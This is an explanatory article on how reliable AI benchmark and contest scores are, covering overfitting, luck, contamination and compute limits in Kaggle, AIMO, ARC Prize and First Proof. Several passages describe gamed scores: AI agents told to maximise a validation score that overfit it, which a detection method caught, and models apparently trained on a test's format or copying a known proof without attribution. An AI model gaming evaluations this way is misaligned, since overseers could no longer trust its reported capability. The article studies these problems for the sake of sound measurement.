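If adaptive overfitting were common, public scores on Kaggle would usually be better than private ones. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) checked this in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions, using the public and private scores Kaggle had published for every submission. Most contests divided their test items between the public and private sets at random, so the gap between the two scores was a fairly clean measure of how much entrants had fitted the public items.

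The 34 contests that used plain accuracy showed little overfitting. The average difference between public and private scores was mostly within two points, and the private score was higher about as often as the public one. Overfitting would have tended to make the public scores higher. The most popular of these contests had 35,247 submissions, and its public and private scores still matched closely. The top 10% of entries had the most opportunity to adapt, and in one of the four largest contests their public scores were too high by about one point.

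A stricter statistical test showed some signs of mild overfitting, with more large gaps between public and private scores than chance would produce, especially among the top entries. But with hundreds of thousands of test items, even a tiny gap is statistically significant. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a later review of the platform's history, likewise found that public and private scores generally move together, though with considerable variance.

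ImageNet was a harder case because researchers had tuned their systems to the same images for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small images, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new ImageNet test and 3 to 15 on the new CIFAR-10 test. At first, these drops look like heavy overfitting.

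The order of the models hardly changed, however, and each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. Adaptive overfitting should have made the gains smaller on the new test, because part of each gain on the old test would not have carried over to new images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. Whatever the reason, the original scores ranked the models well but were a poor guide to their accuracy on new photographs.

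### Why was there so little overfitting?

The attacks show what a determined cheat could do, but most entrants are not trying to cheat. Blum and Hardt suggested that many entrants in effect apply the Ladder's rule themselves. If a team uses the leaderboard only to check whether its latest entry is clearly better than its previous best, it ignores the small differences that an attacker would exploit.

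Entries also tend to resemble one another. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) summarises work by Horia Mania and colleagues, who found that models in ordinary use make very similar predictions. If two models agree on 98 of 100 images, their scores can differ only because of the other two. A thousand such models therefore give far fewer chances for a lucky result than a thousand unrelated ones.

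Feldman and colleagues found that overfitting is also harder when each question has more possible answers. A random guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time, so its score is informative. With 1,000 categories, a random guess is almost always wrong, and learning that it was wrong rules out only one category. They proved that the number of submissions needed for a given false gain grows at least in proportion to the number of categories. They then built the best attack they could on ImageNet. It started from a model already about 75% accurate and chose only between the model's two highest-ranked answers for each image. After 5,000 submissions on 50,000 images, it had gained about 3 points. On a yes-or-no test of the same size, the simple majority vote would gain about 7.

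Bertran and colleagues tested a more general explanation, that successful methods can be described briefly. A good image classifier, for example, might be a standard type of network with a particular learning rate and a few other familiar choices. Few short descriptions exist, so a method that fits into one can't capture much about the quirks of a particular test. The researchers used AI agents, which, unlike humans, can start again with no memory of what they have seen. One agent spent up to several hundred rounds improving a model, using scores on a hidden validation set. Another agent summarised the resulting method in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A fresh agent then tried to rebuild the model using only the summary and the training data.

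The rebuilt model came within 5% of the original's performance, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. With no summary, the fresh agent only matched the first agent's starting point, so the improvement depended on those few words. In another experiment, the agents learned only whether each model beat the previous best, not its score. On all eight datasets they did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. The exact score, which most attacks exploit, seems to be of little use for making real progress.

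To check that the method could detect overfitting, the researchers gave agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score above all else. The agents overfitted substantially in 38 of 102 cases. In all 38, a fresh agent with a 128-token summary failed to reproduce the result. The method wrongly flagged only 6 of the other 64. AI agents can therefore overfit when the rules allow it, but an organiser could look for signs of it.

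Meta's researchers reached a similar conclusion about AI agents that enter old Kaggle contests. Earlier agents got worse when they ran for longer, and their developers blamed overfitting. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the problem was unreliable scoring. The agents scored themselves on changing samples of data, so a poor solution could survive because of a lucky split or a bug. Meta's agent beat about 57% of the human entries after 24 hours and 56% after 72 hours without a fixed hidden test, compared with 72% and 76% with one. Choosing the final entry on unused data made little difference, which suggests that the agent had not overfitted the data it searched on. *AIRA2* adds that true overfitting could still become a problem as agents get more computing power.

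None of these explanations is a guarantee. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), Hardt observes that statisticians told researchers to lock test sets in a vault, and researchers did the opposite. He accepts that benchmarks have worked in some sense, but calls this "more of a hindsight observation than a scientific lesson."

### Tests with 50 to 120 items

The reassuring evidence comes almost entirely from large tests. Roelofs and colleagues suggested at least 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting, while AIMO's first two contests had 50 on each leaderboard and the ARC Prize has 120. In the study of Kaggle, five contests had unusually large gaps between public and private scores, and three of these had a public or private set of between 90 and 209 items. Roelofs and colleagues set them aside as outliers. The gaps shrank among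 the very best entries, which overfitting would not produce, so random error may well explain them. But the study therefore provides little evidence about whether tests of this size are safe.

The experiments with AI agents have the same limitation, since most of their validation sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 items. If an agent receives only yes-or-no feedback, makes up to 50 submissions and improves seven times, Bertran and colleagues' basic formula guarantees that its final score is within 4.7 points of the true score when the set has 5,000 items, but only within 30 points when it has 120.

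The size of the test matters even without an attack. Suppose a team submits ten equally good but unrelated versions of a program that can solve 24% of tasks, and keeps the one with the highest public score. On average, that score will be about 6 percentage points too high on a test of 120 tasks, compared with 0.6 points on a test of 12,000. Real versions are related, so the error is probably smaller, but a team may also submit many more than ten, which would increase it.

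Prize contests do have some protections that many older Kaggle contests lacked. The 2025 ARC Prize received about ten entries per team on average, and Chollet and colleagues changed how Kaggle reported scores to discourage overfitting. The majority-vote attack would fail because random answers to ARC or AIMO problems almost never score anything. An entrant who answered "217" to all fifty AIMO problems would learn only how many of them had that answer, which would usually be none. A cleverer attacker could have a program choose among a few plausible answers to each problem and use the scores to improve the choices, as Feldman and colleagues did on ImageNet, but ten submissions would improve them very little.

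The mild results on Kaggle therefore probably carry over to the final private rankings of these contests, mainly because the rules prevent teams from adapting to the private items. They give much less reason to trust a public score on 50 or 120 items, such as those Frieder reports for the 2026 ARC Prize. Such a score could easily be several points too high even if nobody did anything wrong.

An organiser can also weaken the private set by reusing it. ARC Prize publishes the winners' code and private scores, so if the next contest has the same private tasks, its entrants can start from the methods that did best on them. A handful of published scores reveals very little about 120 tasks, but entrants can learn more with every contest that reuses them.

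## How much of a winning score is luck?

The random error in a contest score comes from two sources. The problems drawn may happen to suit one team's program, and a program built on a language model usually makes random choices as it generates text, so its score can vary between runs.

### The luck of the draw

Suppose a program would solve a share p of all the problems an organiser might choose. If the organiser draws n of them at random, the number it solves has a standard deviation of

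√( n p (1 − p) ).

The winner of AIMO's second contest solved 34 of 50 problems. With p = 0.68, the formula gives a standard error of about 3.3 problems. A range of two standard errors either way, which should contain the true figure about 95% of the time, runs from about 27 to 41 problems. The winner of the 2025 ARC Prize scored 24% on 120 tasks, so the standard error is about 3.9 percentage points and the range is roughly 16% to 32%.

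An unusual draw of problems can also prevent a test from measuring what people care about. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) gives an example, using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US olympiad team. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) normally has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025 it had only one hard problem, and Chen rates only two other problems since 2000 as that difficult. AI systems solved the other five problems and failed that one, which showed only that their ability lay somewhere between medium and extremely hard.

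### One program, 21 scores

AIMO's third contest, AIMO 3, produced unusually good data on how much one program's score varies. Each leaderboard had 50 problems, some as hard as those at the IMO, and an entry had five hours to run on a single Nvidia H100 processor. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) reports the results of submitting the same program 21 times. The program used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It made up to eight attempts at each problem, each with a different random seed, stopped early if four agreed, and chose its answer by weighted majority vote.

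The 21 scores ranged from 34 to 42, with a mean of 39.3 and a standard deviation of 1.7. On a normal curve with those values, a run reaches 42 about 5.6% of the time. Nitarach had 42 submissions in all. If every one had been this program, the chance of at least one score of 42 or more would have been

1 − (1 − 0.056)^42 ≈ 91%.

A team that resubmits an unchanged program and reports its best score will probably overstate the program's average score by nearly three problems or more.

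Noise of this size also makes it hard to tell whether a change has helped. Nitarach tried a prompt that told the model to start by writing code, and the first run scored 41. Two more runs scored 38 and 34, so the average was 37.7, below the original program's average.

Changing the model had a much clearer effect. The smaller gpt-oss-20b, with the same eight attempts per problem, averaged 31.0 over three runs. The gap of about 8 problems was roughly four times the effect of any prompt change, which Nitarach puts at about two problems either way. Nitarach's conclusion that mixing different prompts made the program worse is less secure, because the three mixtures scored 40, 40 and 38 in one run each, and the original program's own scores varied by more than that.

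The same data give a rough idea of which kind of luck matters more. Let q_i be the chance that the program solves problem i on any one run, and p the average of these chances. Then

n p (1 − p) = Σ q_i (1 − q_i) + Σ (q_i − p)².

The left side is the total variance, the square of the standard deviation given earlier. The first sum is the variance between runs on the same problems, and the second is the variance from the draw of easier or harder problems. For Nitarach's program, p is 0.786 and the total variance is 8.4. Variation between runs accounts for 1.7², or 2.9, about a third of the total, and the draw accounts for the remaining 5.5. This split is approximate because it treats the problems as independent, although time spent on one problem left less for the others.

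### Was the winner really better?

Comparing two teams is easier than measuring either one, because both face the same problems and an easy set helps both. Only the problems that exactly one team solved can show which is better. If the teams are equally good, each of those problems is like a coin toss, and a standard method called McNemar's test calculates how often coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven.

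In AIMO's second contest, the winner beat the runner-up by 34 to 31. The best case for the winner is that the winner solved every problem the runner-up did, plus three more. If their programs were equally good, each of those three problems would be like a coin toss, and three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time. So the result is weak evidence that the winner had the better program. By this test, no lead of fewer than six problems is significant at the usual 5% level, however long the contest is.

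The public leaderboard had the same two teams in the opposite order, with the eventual runner-up on 34 and the eventual winner on 33. On the private problems, the runner-up lost three points and the winner gained one. The winner's curse predicts this kind of drop. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high, because a team usually needs some luck as well as a good program to come first. Adaptive overfitting could also have contributed, but chance alone could explain a three-point drop. Another team fell from seventh place to ninth by losing a single point.

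AIMO's first contest had a more convincing winner. The top team solved 29 problems, the second 22, and the third and fourth 21 each, according to iT邦幫忙's *[Day25]誰說打kaggle比賽一定要訓練模型* (2024), a post on a Taiwanese programming site. A lead of seven is statistically significant under McNemar's test as long as the runner-up solved no more than one problem that the winner missed. The next eight teams all solved 20, so their scores gave no basis for deciding which of them deserved the last of the five prize places.

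The winner of the 2025 ARC Prize also scored well above most of the field. Chollet and colleagues report that the third-placed team scored 12.64%, about 11 points behind the winner. That gap is more than twice its standard error, even without counting the precision gained by testing both teams on the same tasks.

### When it pays to gamble

Prizes go to the highest scores, so a team can improve its chances by making its program less predictable. Kosuke Nakago, who works at the Japanese company Sakana AI and competed in AIMO 3, argues in the talk *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify* (2026) that this decided the competition. The final ranking brought what Nakago calls a "big shake".

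Much of the unpredictability came from the time limit. Programs received the problems one at a time in random order and had to divide their time without knowing which problems remained. Some kept working on a problem until most of their attempts agreed, while others answered hard problems after a few attempts, at a greater risk of being wrong.

Rushing a hard problem can sometimes improve the chance of solving it. Suppose the model reaches the right answer in 30% of its attempts and the same wrong answer in 50%. A vote among many attempts will almost always choose the wrong answer, while a single attempt has a 30% chance of being right. Rushing the easier problems loses points on average, but in a large field some of the teams that rush will be lucky on many problems.

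Nakago estimates that if 200 teams submitted a high-variance program, about four would reach 45. For example, a program with a mean of 39 and a standard deviation of 3 would reach 45 about 2.3% of the time, or four or five teams in 200. A better and steadier program, with a mean of 41 and a standard deviation of 1, would almost never reach 45. Nakago compares this to Kaggle's yearly college basketball prediction contest, whose winners usually bet on particular teams.

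The strategy may not have been deliberate, since many entrants could have copied a program without realising it was erratic. Nakago notes that the best publicly shared program was highly variable. The score in its title was 44 out of 50. Nitarach's program, built on a pipeline by the same person, averaged 39.3. If the two were about equally good, only 0.3% of runs would score 44 or more, but a thousand runs would still produce about three such scores. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, report that more than 4,000 teams entered.

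Nakago's team had chosen stability, so this explanation of the result was convenient for them, but the incentive to gamble is real. Nakago's teammate Hiroshi Yoshihara describes their decisions in a talk (Yoshihara (2026), in *SOTAのさらに先へ*). They considered GenSelect, a method from the winners of the second contest in which the model compares several candidate solutions and picks one. They thought it could add 8 points but left it out, partly because its results varied so much. Their entry scored 43 on the public leaderboard and 41.5 on the private one. A user who wants reliable answers might well make the same choice, but a team that only cares about first place should probably take the gamble.

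### Large gaps and missed thresholds

Luck mostly pushes the top score up, so a score that nobody reaches can be more informative than the winning one. AIMO 3 offered about $1.5 million for a score of 47 out of 50. The highest score on the leaderboard was 46 when Nitarach wrote in April 2026, and Nakago reports that nobody reached 47. If several of the thousands of teams had programs that averaged 47, at least one would probably have reached it. It is fairly safe to conclude that the entrants could not reliably score 47 under the contest's limits.

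According to an analysis by the contest's hosts that Nitarach cites, gpt-oss-120b found the right answer at least once in 20 attempts on about 45.5 of the 50 private problems, and on about 49 when it had 100 attempts. Recognising the right answer among those attempts was harder than producing it.

A single team that passes a threshold may just have been lucky. AIMO's first contest reduced this risk by requiring 47 out of 50 on both leaderboards for its largest prize. A program that can solve 90% of such problems has about a 25% chance of scoring at least 47 on one set of 50, but only about a 6% chance on two independent sets. Several teams passing the same threshold is also better evidence than one team passing it. Twelve teams solved at least 20 problems in that contest, so the result hardly depended on one lucky run. However, they all had the same 50 problems, so an easy set would have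 helped all twelve.

Small improvements are much harder to detect. On 285 problems that Yoshihara's team assembled for its own testing, extra training raised the model's majority-vote accuracy from 77.9% to 78.6%, a gain of about 0.4 of a problem on a 50-problem test. If scores varied between runs as much as those of Nitarach's program, each version would need about 160 runs for the difference between their average scores to reach two standard errors.

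### What organisers could change

Yoshihara says the AIMO 3 organisers tried to reduce the noise by running each submission twice and averaging the scores, which explains the half point in 41.5. Public scores were whole numbers, so the averaging seems to have applied only to the final ranking. For a program like Nitarach's, averaging two runs reduces the run-to-run standard deviation from 1.7 problems to 1.2. The total uncertainty falls only from 2.9 problems to 2.6, because the second run uses the same problems. *MathArena* (2025), a leaderboard for mathematics contests, uses four attempts per problem, which halves the noise between runs but doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of problems.

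Only more problems can reduce the luck that comes from which problems are chosen, and halving it takes four times as many. For AIMO that would mean writing 200 new private problems instead of 50, and at the same pace each run would take 20 hours instead of five. Some contests are using fewer problems instead. AIMO Prize (2026) announced a contest in June that has only six, with experts grading full proofs. If each proof were graded simply right or wrong, the standard error could be as large as 20 percentage points.

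In the talk, Nakago suggests either showing programs all the problems at the start, which would remove the luck in managing time, or accepting several answers to each problem, each with a stated confidence. Nakago acknowledges drawbacks, including rules that are harder to understand and new ways to probe the leaderboard for answers.

Organisers could also publish the uncertainty in their scores, which takes almost no extra work. Štefánik and colleagues are planning a contest on predicting whether a model that solved a problem would still solve altered versions of it. They intend to compare the final entries using McNemar's test and to report bootstrap intervals, which come from redrawing the test cases at random many times, with repeats allowed, and recording how much the score varies. These intervals could still be too narrow, because the contest's roughly 240 test cases come from 30 problems,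 each tried on at least eight models. Cases that share a problem are probably related, so redrawing them separately would make the test seem larger than it is.

The organisers' main objection to repeated runs is likely to be the cost, which they could limit by repeating only the entries that might win. Twenty extra five-hour runs for each of the top 20 teams would take 2,000 hours of H100 time and reduce the run-to-run standard deviation to about 0.4 of a problem. One extra run for each of 4,000 teams would take 20,000 hours.

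A prize also needs a winner, but several teams will often tie for first once the uncertainty in their scores is taken into account. In sport, competitors accept that a race goes to whoever was fastest on the day. An organiser can pay the top scorer under the published rules and still report that the second team may have been just as good, or divide the money among teams the test cannot separate.

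## Does a hidden test stay valid once its format is widely known?

A hidden test can lose much of its value without leaking if the public examples are similar enough to the hidden ones. A student who has worked through twenty years of past exams will probably beat an equally able student who has never seen the format, even though neither has seen this year's questions. Chollet and colleagues call the AI version of this "knowledge overfitting". A model that has trained on many public ARC puzzles, or on imitations of them, can do better on the private puzzles. Unlike adaptive overfitting, this doesn't require feedback from the hidden test.

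Chollet and colleagues believe that this is happening with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, although they cannot tell whether developers are doing it on purpose. Their evidence comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Google's model that reasons for longer. The foundation's harness presents each grid as rows of digits and mentions neither ARC nor colours. Yet the model's reasoning included "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." These are the colours that ARC uses for 3 and 6. Matching ARC's ten colours to the ten digits at random would get both right one time in 90. Since the prompt also gave no obvious reason to mention colours at all, the model had almost certainly learned ARC's colour code in training.

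A model can recognise a puzzle's format and still fail to solve the puzzle. The foundation publishes training tasks for people to practise on, so some familiarity with the format is part of the design. Chollet and colleagues think this familiarity helps models on ARC but admit they cannot say by how much.

### Why comparing public and hidden scores misses it

The usual check for contamination is to compare a model's scores on public and hidden items. Let a be the score a model would get if the format were new to it, f the gain from knowing the format, and m the gain from having memorised particular public items. If the two sets are equally hard and of the same kind, then

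public score = a + f + m

hidden score = a + f.

The difference between the two scores is m, because the gain from knowing the format, f, raises both equally and cancels out. Most of a model's hidden-test score could therefore come from f, and the model would still pass the check.

The gap between public and hidden scores is hard to measure on small tests. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025), Poetiq reported in November 2025 that its harness had scored just over 60% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks. ARC Prize verified a score of 54% on the semi-private ones. Each set has 120 tasks, so a gap of six points is about one standard error and could easily be chance. The two tests may also have used different combinations of models. Poetiq expected a larger drop on ARC-AGI-1, because many of the models it builds on do much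 worse on that version's semi-private tasks than on its public ones.

Researchers could measure part of f by replacing the digits with unfamiliar symbols while keeping each puzzle's rule the same. A fall in the score would show how much the model had relied on the usual notation. But the model would still be familiar with the kinds of rules ARC uses. *MathArena* makes the same objection to benchmarks that alter old mathematics problems, since the altered problems still require the same patterns of reasoning.

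How much a widely known format undermines a hidden test depends on what the test is meant to measure. If it is meant to show whether an AI can solve olympiad problems, it hardly matters that the AI learned by practising on them. ARC is more vulnerable because it is meant to measure how well a system handles tasks it could not have prepared for.

### Three versions of ARC

ARC-AGI-1 had problems well before language models could solve it. The foundation later found that the entries to the 2020 contest had together solved 49% of the private tasks, more than twice the winner's share. Most of those programs, including the winner's, relied on brute-force search, so nearly half the test could be solved without general intelligence. The evidence about human performance was also thin, since only two people had tried the private tasks, scoring 97% and 98%.

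ARC-AGI-2 was meant to fix these faults without changing the format. The paper introducing it, *ARC-AGI-2*, describes new tasks designed to distinguish more finely between systems. The foundation also tested the tasks on many more people and matched the difficulty of the public, semi-private and private evaluation sets so that scores on them would be comparable. eWeek reported early scores of 1.3% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.0% for Claude 3.7.

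Matching the public and private sets was good statistical practice, but it also meant that anyone who could generate puzzles like the public ones could use them to prepare a program for the private ones. The winners of the 2025 contest made heavy use of such synthetic puzzles. This was within the rules and took skill, but it is hard to call the resulting program unprepared for the private tasks.

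For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation changed the format to games and stopped using matched sets. It had already tried part of this approach in a $10,000 preview contest, which judged entries on three private games to discourage overfitting, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches V3 interactive benchmark and $10K agent contest* (2025). Because the full version's private games differ in kind from the public ones, practice on the public games should help less. But the gap between public and private scores no longer has a clear meaning. If the private games are harder by an amount d, and knowing the public games doesn't help with them at all, the gap becomes m + f + d, and nobody can separate the three. This is probably a good trade, since public scores mean little when a program can replay human moves.

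The new format did not stay difficult for long. Less than six months after the release, ARC Prize measured 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games. Developers could have trained their models on similar games in those months, but the models were also improving at many other things. The system Frieder describes suggests that a program doesn't need a strategy specially trained for these games. Its agents test guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of moves and write what they learn to files, including confirmed and rejected rules and reusable scripts. The system has no learned policy for exploring and does not train on the test games, though its underlying language model could have been trained on similar ones.

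TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) reported in March that the foundation had started work on a fourth version and planned a fifth, with one release a year for two years if AI progress justified it. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes version 4 as a test of "open-ended innovation".

### Problems written after the models

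Another remedy is to keep the format and use problems that did not exist when the model was trained. MathArena does this with contests written for human students. It usually tests models within hours or days of a contest, too soon for developers to have trained on the problems. It also marks any model released after the contest date.

This also gives a way to measure contamination in older contests. MathArena compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, an American school contest with 30 problems a year. One year's problems might be easier, so MathArena used human results to adjust for difficulty. For example, if students at a given percentile scored five points more in 2024, a model at that level should also score about five points more. Many models did better on the 2024 problems than this predicted, often by 10 to 20 percentage points. QwQ-Preview-32B beat the prediction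 by about 40 points. The excess was much smaller for the HMMT, a contest run by Harvard and MIT students. The HMMT is less famous, so its problems are probably less common in training data.

New contest problems sometimes resemble ones already online. An internet search found similar versions of eight of the 30 AIME problems for 2025 and one of the 30 HMMT problems. Most were among the easier problems, and MathArena judged that they did not affect the overall results. Using new problems also does not prevent familiarity with the format, because a model can practise on decades of earlier AIME papers. The supply of hard contests each year is limited too. By late 2025 the best model averaged 91% across four contests with numerical answers, and MathArena expected such contests to become too easy to be useful, possibly in 2026.

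The K Prize applies the same idea to software. Entrants to its first round had to submit their programs by March 2025. The organisers then built the test from issues (reports of bugs and other problems) posted on the code-sharing site GitHub after the deadline. The winner solved 7.5% of them. At the time, the best systems scored about 75% on SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of older GitHub issues. Contamination can't be assumed to explain the whole difference, because K Prize entrants had to use open-weight models on limited hardware, and the new issues may have been harder.

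### First Proof's first two rounds

First Proof's unpublished problems serve the same purpose in research mathematics. In the first round, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (*First Proof*, 2026) posted ten problems from their own research, each of which had a proof of roughly five pages or less. They posted encrypted answers with the problems and released the key about a week later, which showed that they had the answers from the start without giving them away. Anyone could try the problems with any AI system.

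Howlett (2026) reported in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that when the First Proof team tested public models, the models produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct. One of the correct proofs was for problem 9, for which a nearly identical proof already existed. A sketch of the proof for problem 1 had also been on its author's website, although the models still failed to complete it. Excluding these two problems, the models solved one of eight.

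Although the problems were new, other people's results were harder to interpret. OpenAI thought six of its ten solutions were probably right, but it had used unreleased models with feedback from human mathematicians, and critics soon found possible gaps in at least one proof. Harvard FAS, the university's arts and sciences faculty, later put the combined total for all participants at six or more, but said that some solutions were almost impossible to check and that it was often unclear how much of the work the AI had done.

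The second round, in June 2026, was much stricter. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems themselves, giving them 24 hours to solve ten problems without human help. The human proofs could now be up to eight pages long. Before the test, the contributors tried the problems on several commercial models through a service that kept no record of the questions. They dropped one problem because a model immediately reduced it to a known result, and another because a model's search found a paper that nearly contained the answer. The models failed on all ten remaining problems. As with Humanity's Last Exam, this screening lowers the first scores, although it did not include ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the strongest model in the later test.

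Thirty mathematicians graded the solutions under code names such as Ocelot and Badger. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, which the organisers defined as those the referee would trust a competent mathematician to make unchecked. The four systems together solved seven problems. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the best system, ProofCouncil, solved six. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports six or seven, because some proofs were close to the pass mark. Howlett reports four or five for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro.

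Problem 2 shows that an unpublished problem can still be close to what a model has read. The mathematician Richard Schwartz had recently proved a long-standing conjecture about how short a strip of paper can be, relative to its width, and still form a Möbius band. For First Proof, he restated the question in different terms so that a model could not simply quote his theorem. Three systems solved it, all by translating his published proof into the new setting. Some copied his terminology and even his letter labels without attribution. Schwartz had expected that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't know it might need years.

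The three systems deserve credit for adapting a known proof, which is useful mathematical work, but the result is little evidence of whether they could have found the central idea themselves. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from the existing literature. There were exceptions, such as problem 5, on random processes, which one system solved by a new route that impressed the referees.

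Publishing the referee reports made the results easy to check but complicated later use of the problems. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reused the second round to test whether AI can find errors in proofs. The researchers had to block GitHub and First Proof's website, then check which sites the models had visited, to make sure the models had not looked up the referees' verdicts.

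### Does redesign move the goalposts?

One could object that an organiser who replaces a test whenever AI passes it can always report that AI is failing. ARC seems especially open to this objection because its designers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. The low scores at each launch therefore result partly from this selection. Chollet's definition of AGI also has no fixed target, since he expects to recognise AGI when it becomes impossible to create such tasks.

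The objection is a fair warning about launch-day headlines, since a score of 0.26% on a new test does not mean that AI has got worse or that its success on the old test was an illusion. But the old results are still useful after a new version comes out. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed low for years while language models improved rapidly on other tests, and then in December 2024 OpenAI's o3-preview scored over 75%. The test is now too easy to separate the best systems, but its results still show roughly when AI could first do this kind of reasoning. ARC Prize similarly argues that earlier versions of its test tracked major advances such as reasoning models.

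Knowledge overfitting makes such dates less certain. In the 2026 results that ARC Prize announced on 4 December, four teams passed the 85% threshold on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. No team had come near that threshold a year earlier. Some of the improvement probably came from more capable models and some from another year of practice with the format. The date reliably marks when an open-source program could solve these puzzles on limited hardware, but it is less reliable for any claim about reasoning in general.

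Redesigning the test also makes it possible to measure how long each version lasts. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years and ARC-AGI-2 less than two. ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than nine months before GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it, though only with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. AI companies focused much more on the later versions, so the shrinking times do not reflect capability alone. They are still evidence against the idea that the foundation can keep AI's scores low just by changing the test.

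An organiser can best answer the objection by stating in advance what a pass would mean. Chollet and colleagues partly did this in January 2026. They wrote that engineering was now the main obstacle to reaching the target accuracy on the first two versions, but that matching human efficiency still needed new ideas. Four teams reached the target within the year. The caveat would have looked much more like an excuse if the foundation had first raised it after those results.

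### What replacement costs

The main drawback of a new test is that its scores can't be compared with the old ones. ProofCouncil solved six problems, or perhaps seven, in First Proof's second round and nine in the third. Between the rounds, the underlying models improved, the problems changed and the limit on the length of the human proofs rose from eight pages to 12. With ten problems in each round, a rise from six to nine is also less than two standard errors. Progress is the most likely explanation, but the two scores are weak evidence of how much progress there was.

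School examiners deal with this by repeating some secret questions from one year to the next. AI organisers could do the same, but they would have to hold back questions they would otherwise publish, and each use would expose the repeated questions to commercial models. Organisers could also run the same models on the old and new tests, but this works only if the scores on both are spread out. When ARC-AGI-2 came out, the models eWeek listed all scored between 0% and 1.3%, so the new test hardly distinguished between them.

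Human results can also link one version of a test to the next. This worked well for the AIME because large numbers of similar students take it every year. ARC has no such link because its human comparison has changed with each version. Research problems have no comparable group of test-takers. Abouzaid and colleagues estimated that a typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable questions a year, so having other experts attempt them all under the same conditions would be expensive.

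Keeping the old test makes scores comparable over time but gives everyone longer to learn the format. The rise from 24% to 91% on ARC-AGI-2, for example, was measured on the same test, but everyone had another year to prepare for it. Running the old and new versions together for a time, as ARC Prize did in 2026, gives one series that is comparable with past results and another that is harder to prepare for, but it means paying for two contests.

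## What do limits on compute do to the result?

Every entry to the ARC Prize or AIMO runs on the same type of computer for the same number of hours. The winning score therefore measures what a program can do with that much computing, and organisers choose the amount partly to suit their budgets. These were the limits in the recent contests:

| Contest | Hardware for one run | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
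| AIMO 2 | Four Nvidia L4 processors | 5 hours |
| AIMO 3 | One Nvidia H100 | 5 hours |
| ARC Prize 2025 and 2026, ARC-AGI-2 | Four Nvidia L4 processors | 12 hours |
| ARC Prize 2026, ARC-AGI-3 | One Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | 9 hours |

None of these contests allowed internet access. An L4 is a fairly modest data-centre processor with 24 GB of memory. The H100 has less memory than four L4s combined (80 GB against 96 GB) but is much faster. AIMO's limit averages six minutes for each of the 50 problems. An ARC-AGI-2 run covers the 120 semi-private and 120 private puzzles, which leaves an average of three minutes for each.

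Chollet and colleagues valued the 2025 ARC hardware at about $50 per run and gave entrants twice as much computing as in 2024. That is about 21 cents for each of the 240 puzzles. To win the Grand Prize, an entry also had to cost no more than roughly $2.50 per puzzle, but the hardware limit was already about twelve times stricter.

### Why organisers set limits

The most practical reason to limit compute is cost. If all 15,154 entries to the 2025 ARC Prize had used their full allowance, the computing would have been worth about $758,000, more than the $700,000 Grand Prize. At $31 per puzzle, the price of Poetiq's system that year, the same entries would have cost about $113 million.

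Identical hardware also stops a rich team from buying a higher score by running its program for longer. This makes the contest fairer only on the day of the test, because teams can spend as much as they like on preparation. The 2025 ARC winners trained their model on 3.26 million examples, according to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026), an account of one team's work on the 2026 contest. Nguyen and Trinh themselves report 189 test runs on the hidden puzzles, which would be worth about $9,450 at $50 each.

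ARC Prize also has a more philosophical reason for limiting compute. It considers efficiency part of intelligence, so its *Leaderboard* plots each system's score against its cost per task. This makes sense for ARC, since the brute-force search that won the 2020 contest would presumably solve more puzzles with more compute without becoming any more intelligent. It is less convincing for mathematics, where someone who needs the answer to a hard problem may not care whether it cost 20 cents or $20.

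### Better hardware or a better model?

AIMO 2 offers a rough test of how much the limits matter. On the 50 public-leaderboard problems, the two best entries scored 33 and 34 under contest conditions. AIMO's organisers later reran both on far more powerful hardware, and each scored 35. OpenAI's o3-preview, an early version of its o3 reasoning model, scored between 43 and 50 on the same problems, depending on its setting and on how the organisers counted its answers.

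The gains from better hardware, of one and two problems, are too small to distinguish from luck. The score of Nitarach's AIMO 3 program varied by about that much between runs, with no changes to the program. The gap between the entries and o3-preview is much harder to explain by chance. Even o3-preview's lowest score was eight problems ahead, which is significant under McNemar's test if o3-preview missed no more than two problems that the other entry solved. The comparison also favoured the entrants, because they had been able to adjust their programs based on their scores on these problems.

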